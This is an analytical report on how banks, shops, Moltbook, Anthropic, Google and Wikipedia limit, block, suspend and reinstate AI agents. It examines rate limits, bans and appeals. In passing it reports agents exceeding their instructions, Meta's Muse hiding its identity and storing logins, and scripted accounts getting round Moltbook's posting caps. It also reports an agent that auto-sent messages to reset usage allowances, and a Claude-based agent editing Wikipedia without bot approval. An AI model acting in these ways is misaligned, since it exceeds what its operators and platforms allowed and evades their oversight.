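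There was little evidence of damage. Some agents had reportedly exceeded their instructions, but Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* noted that there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money as a result. Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents even though a source familiar with the bank said it had seen no rogue agents in its systems, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

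The banks also have money at stake. An agent could move a household's savings from an account paying 0.1% to one paying between 3.3% and 5%. On $10,000, the customer would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. An agent that does this is following instructions and serving its user well, so in this respect the bank would be protecting itself from good conduct.

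The shops' reasons are similarly mixed. Amazon complained that Meta had not told it about Muse's visits, and that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Shopping agents could also threaten Amazon's advertising sales, which depend on people browsing. The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?* puts this year's expected sales at about $84 billion. But shopping agents do make many mistakes. In a Visa test of 22 models, described in NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox?*, agents failed in about 43% of runs, and more than half of those failures involved buying something that didn't match the request.

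Some websites block agents by accident. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that Walmart's checks that visitors are human stopped Meta's Muse, even though Walmart is one of Meta's retail partners. Zillow, a property site, acknowledged that its defences against scrapers sometimes block agents it means to allow.

These deliberate exclusions are not sanctions for conduct, because they apply to an agent before it has done anything. If a company's terms give outside agents no permitted way to act, every agent that tries to act breaks them. The company may call it misconduct when an agent logs in with someone else's password, but that violation doesn't help it tell which agents are dangerous.

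Excluding a whole class of agents can contain harm, but it also gives operators no incentive to make their agents behave well. Deterrence depends on how much more likely an agent is to be penalized if it breaks the rules than if it obeys them. If a company shuts out both kinds of agent, that difference is zero, however valuable access may be.

Blocking agents by name rewards those that hide their identity. Search Engine Journal found that by September 22, Amazon's robots.txt disallowed 99 named agents from the entire site, but Amazon could not list Muse because Meta had not published a name for it. Meta had said that Muse's browsing would appear as the user's own activity. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves, but doing so currently makes them easier to exclude.

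For banks, the need to contain damage may be reason enough to exclude agents from some actions. Schwab blocks only 10 to 20 attempts a week to move client money, too few for an ordinary rate limit to catch, yet a single transfer could empty an account. Restricting transfers in advance therefore makes more sense than waiting for a violation. The banks let approved services read balances but not move money, which excludes agents from the most dangerous actions without cutting them off completely. The case for exclusion is weaker for shops, since a customer can usually return a mistaken purchase. Still, Gap and Coach also let agents browse their catalogues but not buy, according to NDTV Profit.

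Wells Fargo instead relies on customers to choose agents carefully, since they may have to bear the loss if an agent makes a bad payment. Its terms may not settle every dispute, though. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* notes that existing consumer protections may still apply to unauthorised electronic transfers.

An agent excluded because it belongs to a banned class has no violation to appeal or correct. Its operator has to get permission, often through a business deal. Yelp admits agents only under a paid data licence, according to UA.News' *Yelp, Delta and banks restrict AI agents on their services*. Inc. Russia reports that Target bans unauthorised agents but keeps a list of approved ones, including tools from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Target can change that list at any time, so it could remove one misbehaving agent without removing the others. Other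 companies could do the same if agents had a reliable way to identify themselves. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy to tell companies when an agent is acting for a customer.

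## Moltbook: posting limits on a social network for agents

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post in topic communities, comment and vote, much as people do on Reddit. Every agent has an account, whereas a website often can't tell one automated visitor from another. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, opened it to AI agents only on 28 January 2026 (Lichtenberg, *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box*, 2026). By 29 March, it had about 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). Meta agreed to buy it that month, Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

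### How an agent joins

To join Moltbook, a user gives an agent the address of the site's instruction file. The agent signs itself up and sends back a claim link, and the user posts on X to confirm ownership. Willison recorded these steps from the site's homepage. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) also describes an email check.

Claiming an agent ties it to an X account, which may reveal little about the person behind it. Among the roughly 107,000 X accounts that Zerhoudi and colleagues linked to agents, the median had no followers, and 71% had neither a profile picture nor a bio. Nearly all the accounts controlled exactly one agent, so Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that Moltbook has no bot farms. But an operator with 100 X accounts would look like 100 separate people in this data. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts contrary evidence from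 the security firm Wiz, which found in an exposed database that about 17,000 human owners were behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each.

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps a language-model agent working on its user's computer. The agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook at regular intervals and carries out the steps. Moltbook can therefore slow down thousands of agents by editing this one file. An agent that posts at most once per visit can make six posts a day if it checks in every four hours, and 48 if it checks in every half hour. This throttle works only on agents that follow the checklist, and an operator can bypass it by writing a short script that sends posts straight to the server.

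### The written limits

The posting limit was reportedly one post every 30 minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues traced other rules through 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files, dated from 30 January to 5 March 2026. They identified six changes and compared activity in the week before each change with activity in the week after. For the last change, the period after was only four days.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Measured effect |
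|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | None visible |
| 5 February | Check-in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts that received a comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | In an agent's first 24 hours, at most 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community | Actions on an agent's first day fell 88% |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the general community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell 83% |
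| 25 February | A maths puzzle before a post becomes public | Posts rose 160%; share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with advice not to post just because time has passed | Posts fell 48% |

The maths puzzle can stop a simple spam script, but it can also keep out honest agents that run on weak models, as can the word puzzles proposed for websites. According to Digital Today, Moltbook introduced new terms in mid-March that made users fully responsible for what their agents do.

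### Accounts far above the limit

Some accounts posted far more than the limits allowed. *When Agents Talk* (2026) traced 7,179 spam posts on 31 January to two accounts. Under the limit of one post every half hour, they could have made only 96 between them that day. The busiest account in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about 426 a day.

The comment limit failed even more clearly. Li found four accounts that produced 131,399 comments, 32% of all those collected up to 5 February. They posted almost all of these on 5 February itself, averaging about 29,500 comments each, nearly 300 times the written limit. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds, which suggests a shared script. Another account made 8,337 comments in about ten hours, although a 20-second cooldown would have allowed only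 1,800.

Moltbook evidently did not enforce the comment limit on these accounts. That may be the main reason Zerhoudi and colleagues saw no effect from the limit, though they suggest that an influx of new agents hid the effect.

The four accounts' share of comments then fell to 0.5%. In the abstract, Li attributes the drop to an intervention by the platform, but the comparison can't establish that, because Li collected every available comment up to 5 February and only a selection afterwards, and the accounts' operator may have stopped. The 32% is a share of only the comments Li collected. Moltbook counted 3.86 million comments by 10 February, and the 131,399 known comments from these accounts are 3.4% of that total.

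### Hard limits and soft advice

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints, such as action caps, changed behaviour immediately, but that agents ignored soft guidance until it became a step in the checklist. Advice to upvote good posts, for example, had little effect for weeks. The general idea is plausible, since a server can enforce a limit without an agent's cooperation, but the six changes are weaker evidence for it than the headline numbers make them appear.

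The cap on new agents is supposed to be the clearest case. After it was introduced, an agent's average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0, but the average number of posts fell only from 3.78 to 3.57, still above the supposed maximum of three. Some agents may have first posted more than a day after signing up, when the cap no longer applied to them.

Nearly all of the decline came from other actions, presumably comments, which fell from an average of 29.1 to 0.4. If newcomers had been keeping to the earlier limit of 100 comments a day, lowering it to 20 would have cut any agent's comments by at most four fifths, leaving an average of at least 5.8. So either the earlier limit was not working or something else also reduced commenting. Comments were falling across the whole site at the time, from 2.2 million on the busiest day in early February to fewer than 10,000 a day on 11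 and 12 February.

The cryptocurrency rule has a similar problem. Zerhoudi and colleagues call it a filter, but they quote it as a written prohibition in an instruction file. Cryptocurrency posts in the general community fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but their share of posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. These figures imply that other posts in the community, which no rule prohibited, also fell by about 79%, so the rule itself probably had a small effect.

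The March checklist included advice to post less but no cap on posts. Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day, a large response to soft advice, but posting had surged in late February and remained above the pre-surge level of 12,176 a day. Making advice a step in the checklist doesn't guarantee that agents follow it. The same checklist made replying to comments on an agent's own posts the top priority, yet the share of threads in which the author took part stayed at about 13%. Upvoting also became an explicit step, but the share of comments that received an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

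Zerhoudi and colleagues judge the maths puzzle a failure because posts and spam both surged after it, but if unverified posts stayed hidden, the puzzle kept most of the surge out of public view. The total number of posts rose 160%, while the share that passed verification fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, so verified posts rose 19%, from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day. The spam rate among verified posts matters more than the overall rate, but the published rates don't separate verified posts from unverified ones. Moltbook also relaxed its advice on following other agents at the same time. The puzzle may be older than 25 February, because *When Agents Talk* dates verification to early February and many posts already had a verified status before the change.

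### Locked out until the operator acts

Moltbook also accidentally locked out every agent at once. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* describes how the site went offline after researchers found the exposed database, which contained 1.5 million agents' access keys, and reset them all. An agent could not return without a new key, however long it waited. The reset was a security measure rather than a sanction, but it resembles a suspension that lasts until the operator acts.

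Li used the restart as a natural experiment. OpenClaw agents check in on a schedule, so Li treated regular gaps between an agent's posts as a sign of autonomy and irregular gaps as a sign that a person was prompting it. Li measured irregularity by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, and classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were classed as human-influenced, compared with 36.9% overall.

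This is to be expected, since an operator who is using an agent notices the lockout and fetches a new key, while an agent left running on its own waits until someone remembers it. But the measurement has a serious flaw, because the outage makes an agent's timing look irregular. Suppose an agent has ten four-hour gaps between posts and then one of 44 hours, which is how long Li says the shutdown lasted. Its coefficient is about 1.5, so it counts as human-influenced although nobody prompted it. Unless the calculation leaves out the outage gap, any agent that posted before the outage and came back promptly is likely to be misclassified.

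Li's separate analysis of only the posts from 3 to 6 February, after the restart, also points to this problem. The share of autonomous agents was 47.9%, up from 9.2% before the restart. Li attributes the rise to autonomous agents needing no manual reconfiguration, which contradicts the explanation of the 87.7%. The other numbers are also questionable. The 36.9% baseline comes from Li's first version, and the revised classification puts the overall share at 54.8%. The times given for the outage add up to 68 hours rather than 44.

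The direction of the effect is still plausible. If it is right, requiring the operator to act favors agents with attentive operators rather than well-behaved agents. Spammers can be very attentive, and the share of promotional posts rose from 20.1% before the shutdown to 28.0% after it. Of 629 agents that Li classified as autonomous in the first days of data, 474 never posted in the later period. Many of these were probably abandoned experiments, but a suspension that the operator must act to lift is as permanent as a ban for an honest agent whose operator has stopped checking.

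For a faulty agent, the same requirement can be useful because a person has to look at the agent before it starts again. A platform could protect honest agents better by sending operators a clear notice and giving them plenty of time to respond. Fetching a new key is weak evidence that the operator has fixed anything. Asking for a description of the fix, or running a short trial at a low rate, would give the platform more evidence.

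### What a limit per account adds up to

Even a perfectly enforced posting limit applies to each account separately. At one post every 30 minutes, an account can make 48 posts a day, so 1,000 accounts can make 48,000. That is more than twice the median for the whole site in March and April 2026, which *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) reports as 20,421 posts a day. On 9 February, Moltbook received 371,085 posts, which about 7,700 accounts could have made without exceeding the limit.

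Growth in the number of new agents also outweighed the cap on their posting. In the week before the cap took effect, 24,478 agents joined and made about 92,500 posts on their first days. In the week after, 68,629 joined and made about 245,000. The average newcomer posted slightly less, but newcomers together posted 2.6 times as much.

Moltbook could limit posts per owner instead of per agent. An owner with 88 agents could then make 48 posts a day rather than 4,224. But the limit would depend on the claim that identifies each owner, and someone willing to open 88 X accounts could get around it.

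A tighter limit on new accounts raises the number of accounts an attack needs, provided the platform catches bad ones quickly. If Moltbook banned every spam account at the end of its first day, a spammer limited to three posts per new account would need 16,000 accounts a day, instead of 1,000, to make 48,000 posts. If Moltbook took a week to catch them, the limit would matter much less, because each account would have made three posts on the first day and 288 over the next six.

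### Why newcomers have to bear a cost

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed why communities treat newcomers with suspicion when new identities are free. In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs each round to play the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone can see each name's past behaviour. After each round, some players leave and new ones replace them. Players can change their names at any time, so nobody can tell a returning cheat from a real newcomer. Players also occasionally defect by mistake.

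Suppose two players who cooperate earn 1 point each and two who defect earn nothing. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. If everyone trusts newcomers, a player can defect, change names and defect again, earning 2 points every round instead of 1. The other players can't punish this because the bad reputation stays with the old name, so cooperation breaks down.

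Cooperation can survive if newcomers start at a disadvantage. Established players defect against a newcomer, who has to cooperate anyway to gain their trust. In its first round, the newcomer loses 1 point where an established player would have earned 1, which puts it 2 points behind. A member who cheats gains 1 point but then has to take the 2-point setback again under a new name. Cheating therefore brings no net gain as long as the player has at least an even chance of staying for another round.

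The dues also fall on honest newcomers and waste some of the gains from cooperation. A newcomer and an established player together earn 1 point instead of a possible 2. If 5% of the players are new in each round, about 9.5% of pairs are mixed, and the population loses nearly 5% of what full cooperation would bring.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does much better than this one in a large population where mistakes happen. If players trusted newcomers and punished them only after somebody had cheated, they would still be punishing newcomers almost all the time. The threat would do no harm if nobody ever cheated, but in a population of 1,000, with each player defecting by mistake in 1% of rounds, only about one round in 23,000 passes without a defection.

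Moltbook's first-day cap is a weak form of dues. A newcomer in the model loses points to others, whereas a new Moltbook agent only has to wait. An operator can register 1,000 accounts, leave them idle for a day and then use them all at the full rate. Dues deter replacement identities better if an operator can't meet them for many accounts at once, for instance if each account must make a number of useful contributions before its limit rises.

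An entry fee can take the place of dues. If every new identity costs enough, the community can trust newcomers from the start, because a cheat has to pay again after each offence. But the fee also keeps out honest participants who expect to gain little. In the earlier example, only a cost of at least 80 deterred the operator. An agent whose access is worth 10 a day would earn back a fee of 80 in eight days, but a hobbyist's agent whose access is worth 50 in total would stay away.

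Friedman and Resnick also considered free identifiers that nobody can replace. An authority checks that a person has not already had a pseudonym in a given community, then issues one. Encryption prevents the authority from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. The community can then treat newcomers well, because a cheat can't come back as one. Bans become much more powerful, but mistaken ones also do much more harm, since an innocent agent's operator can't start again either. Permanent identifiers therefore make appeals and temporary suspensions more important.

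Meta seems to want something of this kind. Meta executive Vishal Shah described Moltbook as a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners", as quoted in The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions*. Such a registry would limit replacement identities only if Meta could recognise an owner who returned under another name. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, with data up to 29 March, found that Moltbook did not verify whether agents were authentic.

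### A cap on scientific papers

In October 2026 arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before journals review them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Total submissions still rose that month.

The increase doesn't show that the cap had no effect, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. Submissions had been growing for years, and they also vary with the academic calendar. The cap affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers, and a larger rise among everyone else can outweigh a fall in their submissions. If the cap led 500 people to submit two papers each instead of five, it prevented 1,500 submissions, even though the total grew.

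A better test would compare how many people submitted three or more papers a month before the cap with how many submitted exactly two afterwards, and check whether their co-authors began submitting more. Co-authors are the obvious way around the limit, since a team of five can still submit ten papers a month. Scientists have less reason than spammers to invent new identities, because they want credit under their own names.

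## Anthropic and always-on agents: from usage limits to loss of access

OpenClaw, the program behind most of Moltbook's agents, runs on its user's computer, but the language model it calls often runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic. That company can slow or stop the agent on every site at once.

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models by subscription and through an API, which lets programs call the models directly and is priced per token. A subscription costs individuals up to $200 a month and covers use up to certain limits. An agent that runs day and night on a subscription costs its operator nothing extra until it reaches a limit.

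### Weekly limits

Subscriptions already had a limit that reset every five hours. In an email on 28 July 2025, copied in *Claude Code weekly rate limits* (2025), Anthropic told customers that it would add weekly limits from 28 August. The company expected the new limits to affect less than 5% of users.

Anthropic said that some customers were breaking its rules by sharing accounts or reselling access. Its other reason was the cost of serving some customers who ran Claude continuously in the background. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic called such uses "remarkable" and said it wanted to enable them, but a few of these customers were very expensive to serve, including one on a $200 plan who had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

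The five-hour limit curbs bursts of use, and the weekly limit curbs the total. One subscriber estimated in April 2026 that filling a five-hour window used about 10% of the weekly allowance. At that rate, an agent that filled every window would use up its weekly allowance in about 50 hours. Access returns automatically when the limit it reached resets.

VentureBeat reported that developers accused Anthropic of punishing many people for the actions of a few. Customers who stayed under the limits lost nothing, but the limits treated a reseller the same as a developer running one long job. Anthropic kept the weekly limits when it later restricted outside software, and it did not say it was adding the restrictions because the limits had failed.

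### Blocked software and banned accounts

A harness is the software that gives a model instructions and carries out the model's actions. Some outside harnesses ran on subscriptions by posing as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In January 2026, Anthropic employee Thariq Shihipar announced tighter safeguards against this. VentureBeat reported that the change disrupted work for users of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Shihipar also acknowledged that abuse filters had mistakenly banned some accounts.

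Customers whose harness stopped working because of the block could still use Claude Code, but customers banned by mistake lost their whole subscription. A provider that only wants to keep out a program can block it without banning the people who use it.

More complaints followed in February, when customers on $200 plans reported bans without warning. One said the ban came just after a 12-month renewal. An Anthropic employee replied that the company had not changed anything, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). These reports don't establish why the customers lost access, but they suggest that some did not know the reason.

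### The end of subscription coverage

Anthropic explained its next change in an email to customers, which firloop posted in *Tell HN*. From 4 April 2026, subscriptions would no longer cover outside harnesses. Enforcement would start with OpenClaw, because such tools put an "outsized strain" on Anthropic's systems. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had announced the change publicly only a day earlier.

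The change ended flat-rate pricing for one kind of software but did not cut off access to the models. Customers kept their accounts and could still use Claude's own products under their subscriptions. To keep using OpenClaw, they could turn on "extra usage", which was billed separately, or pay through the API. Anthropic offered a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription, discounts of up to 30% on extra usage bought in advance, and refunds.

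Subscribers in the same discussion disagreed about whether the change was necessary. One argued that the existing limits already controlled capacity, and that Claude Code's own scheduling feature could use up an allowance as fully as OpenClaw. Another replied that flat rates work only because most people use a small part of their allowance, perhaps 15%. If that guess is right and one subscriber in ten switches to an agent that uses the full allowance, total use rises by 57% without anyone exceeding a limit.

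Both points can be true. The second explains why Anthropic might need to reduce heavy use, but not why it should treat outside software differently. A third subscriber suggested making heavy round-the-clock use count more toward the limit, which would force any agent to take breaks. If the only problem is overuse, this seems fairer than a rule based on which program sends the requests.

Cherny answered that "engineering constraints" mattered more than hostility to open source. The Indian Express reports in *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy charging extra* (2026) that he had contributed changes to improve OpenClaw's use of the prompt cache, which stores processed text so that the servers don't have to process it again. Poor use of the cache could make one harness more expensive than another for the same work.

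OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, accused Anthropic of acting from a commercial motive, copying popular features into its own closed product and then locking out open source. He had an interest of his own, having joined OpenAI, a competitor. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026), Steinberger said he and a colleague had managed only to delay the change by a week, but he credited Cherny with softening its impact.

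### How a price can replace a throttle

Under a flat rate, an operator has reason to run any task worth more than nothing, even one that costs the provider a dollar. If the provider charges what each task costs, the operator runs only the tasks worth at least their cost.

Suppose an agent checks an inbox every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, and each check costs its operator one cent, for a total of $28.80 a day. Checking every ten minutes would cost $1.44, so most operators would slow the agent down themselves. Someone whose agent watches for failures in a hospital's computers might reasonably keep paying for the faster rate, but a uniform cap would slow both agents equally.

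Charging for usage suits an agent that uses too much but does no harm, because the provider doesn't have to prove a violation or work out anyone's intentions. The bill also goes directly to the operator, who can change the agent's settings.

The drawback is that a price slows people with small budgets most. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, an analyst found that his agent would cost $25 to $50 a day after the April change, or $750 to $1,500 over 30 days. He considered this unacceptable, compared with $100 or $200 a month for his type of subscription.

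Charging for usage also does not contain a faulty agent unless there is a spending cap. An agent stuck in a loop keeps adding to the bill until someone notices. Even useful agents can cost more than their operators expect. ServiceNow and Uber had used up their AI token budgets for the year by May, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

In May, Anthropic tried to find a middle way by announcing a separate monthly credit for agents, including those running on OpenClaw. Customers responded angrily. On 15 June, Anthropic said the new system was live, then paused it about two hours later, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (凤凰网, 2026). Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) explained that third-party apps would still draw on subscription limits for the time being.

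Customers could easily have been confused about what they would pay. In July, Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, quoted a warning in an outside coding tool that third-party harness use was billed per token and did not count toward plan limits. Both statements could be correct if they referred to different ways of connecting, such as apps built with Anthropic's developer kit and tools that used a subscription login directly. But operators need to know which price applies before they can respond to it sensibly.

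Since 7 October, the $100 and $200 plans have included monthly API credits equal to their price, according to the Vietnamese news report *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude* (Soha, 2026). The $200 credit would run the Forrester analyst's agent for four to eight days. At the end of October, Anthropic also began removing the five-hour limit for verified customers on the $200 plan while keeping the weekly one. This lets their agents work in longer bursts without increasing the weekly total. New accounts keep the five-hour limit until Anthropic verifies them.

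### Customers a price does not stop

An agent that runs all night within its allowance breaks no rule, so a cap or a price is enough to manage it. Breaching the provider's terms is different, though a customer may do so unknowingly. A customer who connects a forbidden harness by mistake needs an explanation and a block on that connection, while one who deliberately resells access may stop only after losing the account.

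Malicious users pose a harder problem. Suppose a fraud earns $500 and needs $5 worth of tokens. To make it unprofitable, the provider would have to raise the price a hundredfold, which would drive away honest customers long before it stopped the fraud. The payment would also go to the provider, not the victims. A higher price doesn't deter someone who pays with a stolen card. The provider therefore has to cut off malicious users' access and make it hard for them to return.

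Anthropic's rules include sanctions for all these cases. A revised usage policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, bans reselling subscriptions through proxies and using stolen or fake payment details. The Russian news article *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic may warn violators, limit the speed and volume of their access, suspend them or terminate their service. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce its restrictions on subscription logins without prior notice.

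Between January and September 2026, Anthropic may have earned $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion, or 5–7% of its revenue, from users who broke its access rules, according to Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026), which cites reporting on the company's stock market filing. The violations were unauthorised resale and use from countries where Claude is unavailable. Anthropic explained that finding and blocking such users takes time, and that it receives their payments until then. It therefore earns money from slow detection, whether or not it intends this.

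Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). These figures cover every kind of violation, not only those involving agents.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
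| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The higher share of successful appeals may mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that it reviewed appeals more generously, or that more innocent people appealed. The number of mistaken bans is unknown, because about 96% of bans led to no appeal. A spammer with many disposable accounts has little reason to appeal, but an innocent customer may not appeal either.

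### Google's Antigravity suspensions

In February 2026, Google suspended customers who had used OpenClaw through their subscriptions to Antigravity, its coding service. Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, wrote that a massive increase in "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for others. He said Google needed to shut off these users quickly, but that some had not known about the rule and would be given a way to regain access, VentureBeat reported.

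"Malicious" seems the wrong word for most of what Mohan described. Many of the accounts sent over 90% of their traffic through outside software, which is evidence of overuse and a breach of terms but not of intent to harm. One customer reported that OpenClaw had switched to an Antigravity login without permission. That would be a software fault, which the customer could have fixed after a warning.

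Customers paying $250 a month complained that they had received no warning. One described an instant lockout with no email or grace period in *$250/mo Ultra Subscriber Banned Without Warning*. Steinberger called Google's response "pretty draconian", according to DeepakNess in *Google bans users for using Antigravity with OpenClaw*.

Google gave conflicting accounts of what the suspensions covered. PiunikaWeb reported that Mohan said customers had lost access only to Antigravity. But a support reply that a customer posted in *Account Restricted Without WARNING* confirmed that the suspension also covered Gemini CLI, a separate coding tool. Some customers said they had lost their entire Google accounts. One posted a notice that an account had been disabled, but the notice did not mention OpenClaw, so the cause is uncertain.

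In the same support reply, Google said its "zero tolerance policy" prevented it from reversing the suspension. On 27 February, however, Google welcomed back everyone it had restricted for using outside tools. Staff announced an automated process to restore all the affected accounts, and several customers in *Account Restricted Without WARNING* confirmed that they had regained access. Google kept its ban on outside tools and directed people who wanted to use them to its API.

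| | Anthropic, April 2026 | Google, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Email before enforcement | None, according to many customers |
| What customers lost | Subscription coverage for outside harnesses | Antigravity and Gemini CLI; a few reported losing more |
| What still worked | Claude's own products and paid access for outside harnesses | Most other Google services, according to Mohan |
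| Way back to outside agents | Turn on extra usage or use the API | Use the API; the suspended login stayed off limits to outside tools |
| Way back to the provider's own tool | Not needed | General restoration in late February |

Anthropic's April change was much gentler on customers, although its earlier automatic bans had a similar problem to Google's. If they could recognise requests from outside harnesses, both companies could have reduced the load immediately by blocking those requests and leaving the accounts open. Google's figure for outside traffic suggests that the company could identify much of that traffic.

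Google promised clearer steps for restoring accounts, but customers continued to report problems. *Request for Account Review* (2026) describes a customer who lost access in April and had to infer from error messages and research that the likely cause was OpenCode. *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal* describes another who considered the suspension a false positive and found that the appeal form had a checkbox but no space for an explanation.

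*Appeal* describes a third customer, whose first suspension notice did not name the cause. The customer assumed that OpenClaw was responsible, stopped using it with a Google login, and regained access in three days. Google then suspended the account again. According to the customer, the actual cause was an extension that automatically sent messages to trigger early resets of the usage allowance, and it was still running. Naming the extension in the first notice might have prevented the second suspension.

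## Wikipedia's bots and a proposed quarantine for broken agents

Some of Google's suspended customers had to guess which rule they had broken and how to get back in. English Wikipedia publishes in advance the rules for bots, the programs that have edited it since 2002, and how a blocked bot can return. Its volunteers write these rules, decide which bots may run, and block the ones that go wrong.

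### A licence for each task

A Wikipedia bot makes changes without a person deciding on each one. As of May 2024, Wikipedia's bot policy held bots to high standards because they can edit much faster than people, each edit gets less scrutiny, and a malfunction can cause severe disruption.

The operator needs a separate account for the bot, with a name that shows a program is editing and a user page that identifies the operator. The operator then files a public request stating what the bot will do, how often and how fast it will run, and whether a person supervises it. The Bot Approvals Group, a panel of volunteers with programming experience, typically allows a short trial, during which the operator reviews the edits and fixes any mistakes. If the trial goes well and other editors support the task, the group can approve it.

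Approval covers only that task, and a completely new task usually needs another request. The policy quotes an editor who compares approval to a driving licence. People who drive without a licence can get into trouble even if they drive well, and a licence doesn't entitle anyone to speed.

Unsupervised bots must also avoid most changes that depend on context. They normally may not even correct spelling, since a program can't reliably tell a mistake from a deliberate misspelling in a quotation. One exception is reverting vandalism, where editors can agree to tolerate a certain rate of false positives. Bots with administrator powers could do more damage, so only administrators may operate them, and the operators must shut them down at the first sign of incorrect behaviour.

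### Speed limits and stop buttons

By convention, a bot makes at most 20 edits a minute unless it has explicit approval to go faster. Tasks that aren't urgent should run slowly enough for people to review the edits. Bots can also check how far Wikipedia's databases have fallen behind and slow down when the load is high.

A limit of twenty edits a minute still allows 28,800 a day, so it does little on its own to contain a faulty bot. At that speed, the bot makes 9,600 bad edits if nobody notices for eight hours, and 200 if someone stops it after ten minutes. Many bots have a stop button on their user page, and the policy tells editors to try it first when a bot causes a significant problem. If there is no button, or the case is urgent, they can ask administrators for a block, but must notify the operator. For minor faults, a message to the operator is enough.

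### Blocks that last until the repair

A blocked account can read Wikipedia but not edit it. Under the April 2024 version of Wikipedia's blocking policy, blocks are meant to prevent damage and disruption, not to punish. Administrators should therefore not normally block someone over a problem that has clearly ended, and should base the length of a block on how likely the behaviour is to recur. Deterrence counts as prevention under the policy, and blocks may get longer when problems return.

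An indefinite block has no expiry date, but administrators can lift it. For a malfunctioning bot, it works as a conditional suspension, which administrators should lift once the operator has repaired the bot. A "ban" on Wikipedia is a formal withdrawal of permission to edit, which administrators may enforce with a block. An indefinite block becomes a ban in practice only if no administrator is willing to lift it.

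| Problem | Usual response | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Minor fault | Message to the operator | Not needed |
| One faulty task among several | Disable that task, if the bot allows it | Repair the task |
| Serious malfunction | Stop button or block | Repair the bot |
| Bot without approval | Indefinite block | Get approval |
| Account used only for vandalism | Indefinite block, often without warning | Successful appeal |

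By default, blocking an account also blocks the network addresses it uses, which makes it harder for the operator to return under a new account. Administrators should turn this option off for malfunctioning and unapproved bots, so that the operator and any other bots at the same address can keep editing. The operator can then discuss the problem from a personal account while the bot is blocked.

A partial block is narrower still, covering up to ten pages or whole types of page, such as all articles. An administrator could use one to keep a bot out of articles while it continues to post maintenance reports elsewhere. *Sanctions against editors should not be punitive*, an essay by Wikipedia editors, argues that partial blocks sometimes help the project more than indefinite ones, and that short blocks can aggravate people without teaching them anything. A short block is also a poor choice for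 a broken bot, because the bug will still be there when the block expires.

Administrators must give a clear and specific reason for each block. The account can normally still post on its own talk page, where other editors leave it messages, and can appeal there to an uninvolved administrator. The policy doesn't explain how an administrator should verify a repair. Operators don't have to publish their code, so unless the bot goes through another trial, the administrator may have to rely on the operator's word that it has been fixed.

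### The agent called Tom

In the first week of March 2026, an account named TomWikiAssist began editing pages about AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also wrote new articles, including "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight". Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account then disclosed that it was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude and running on OpenClaw, and added a statement to its user page taking responsibility for checking its sources. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* is the fullest report of the episode.

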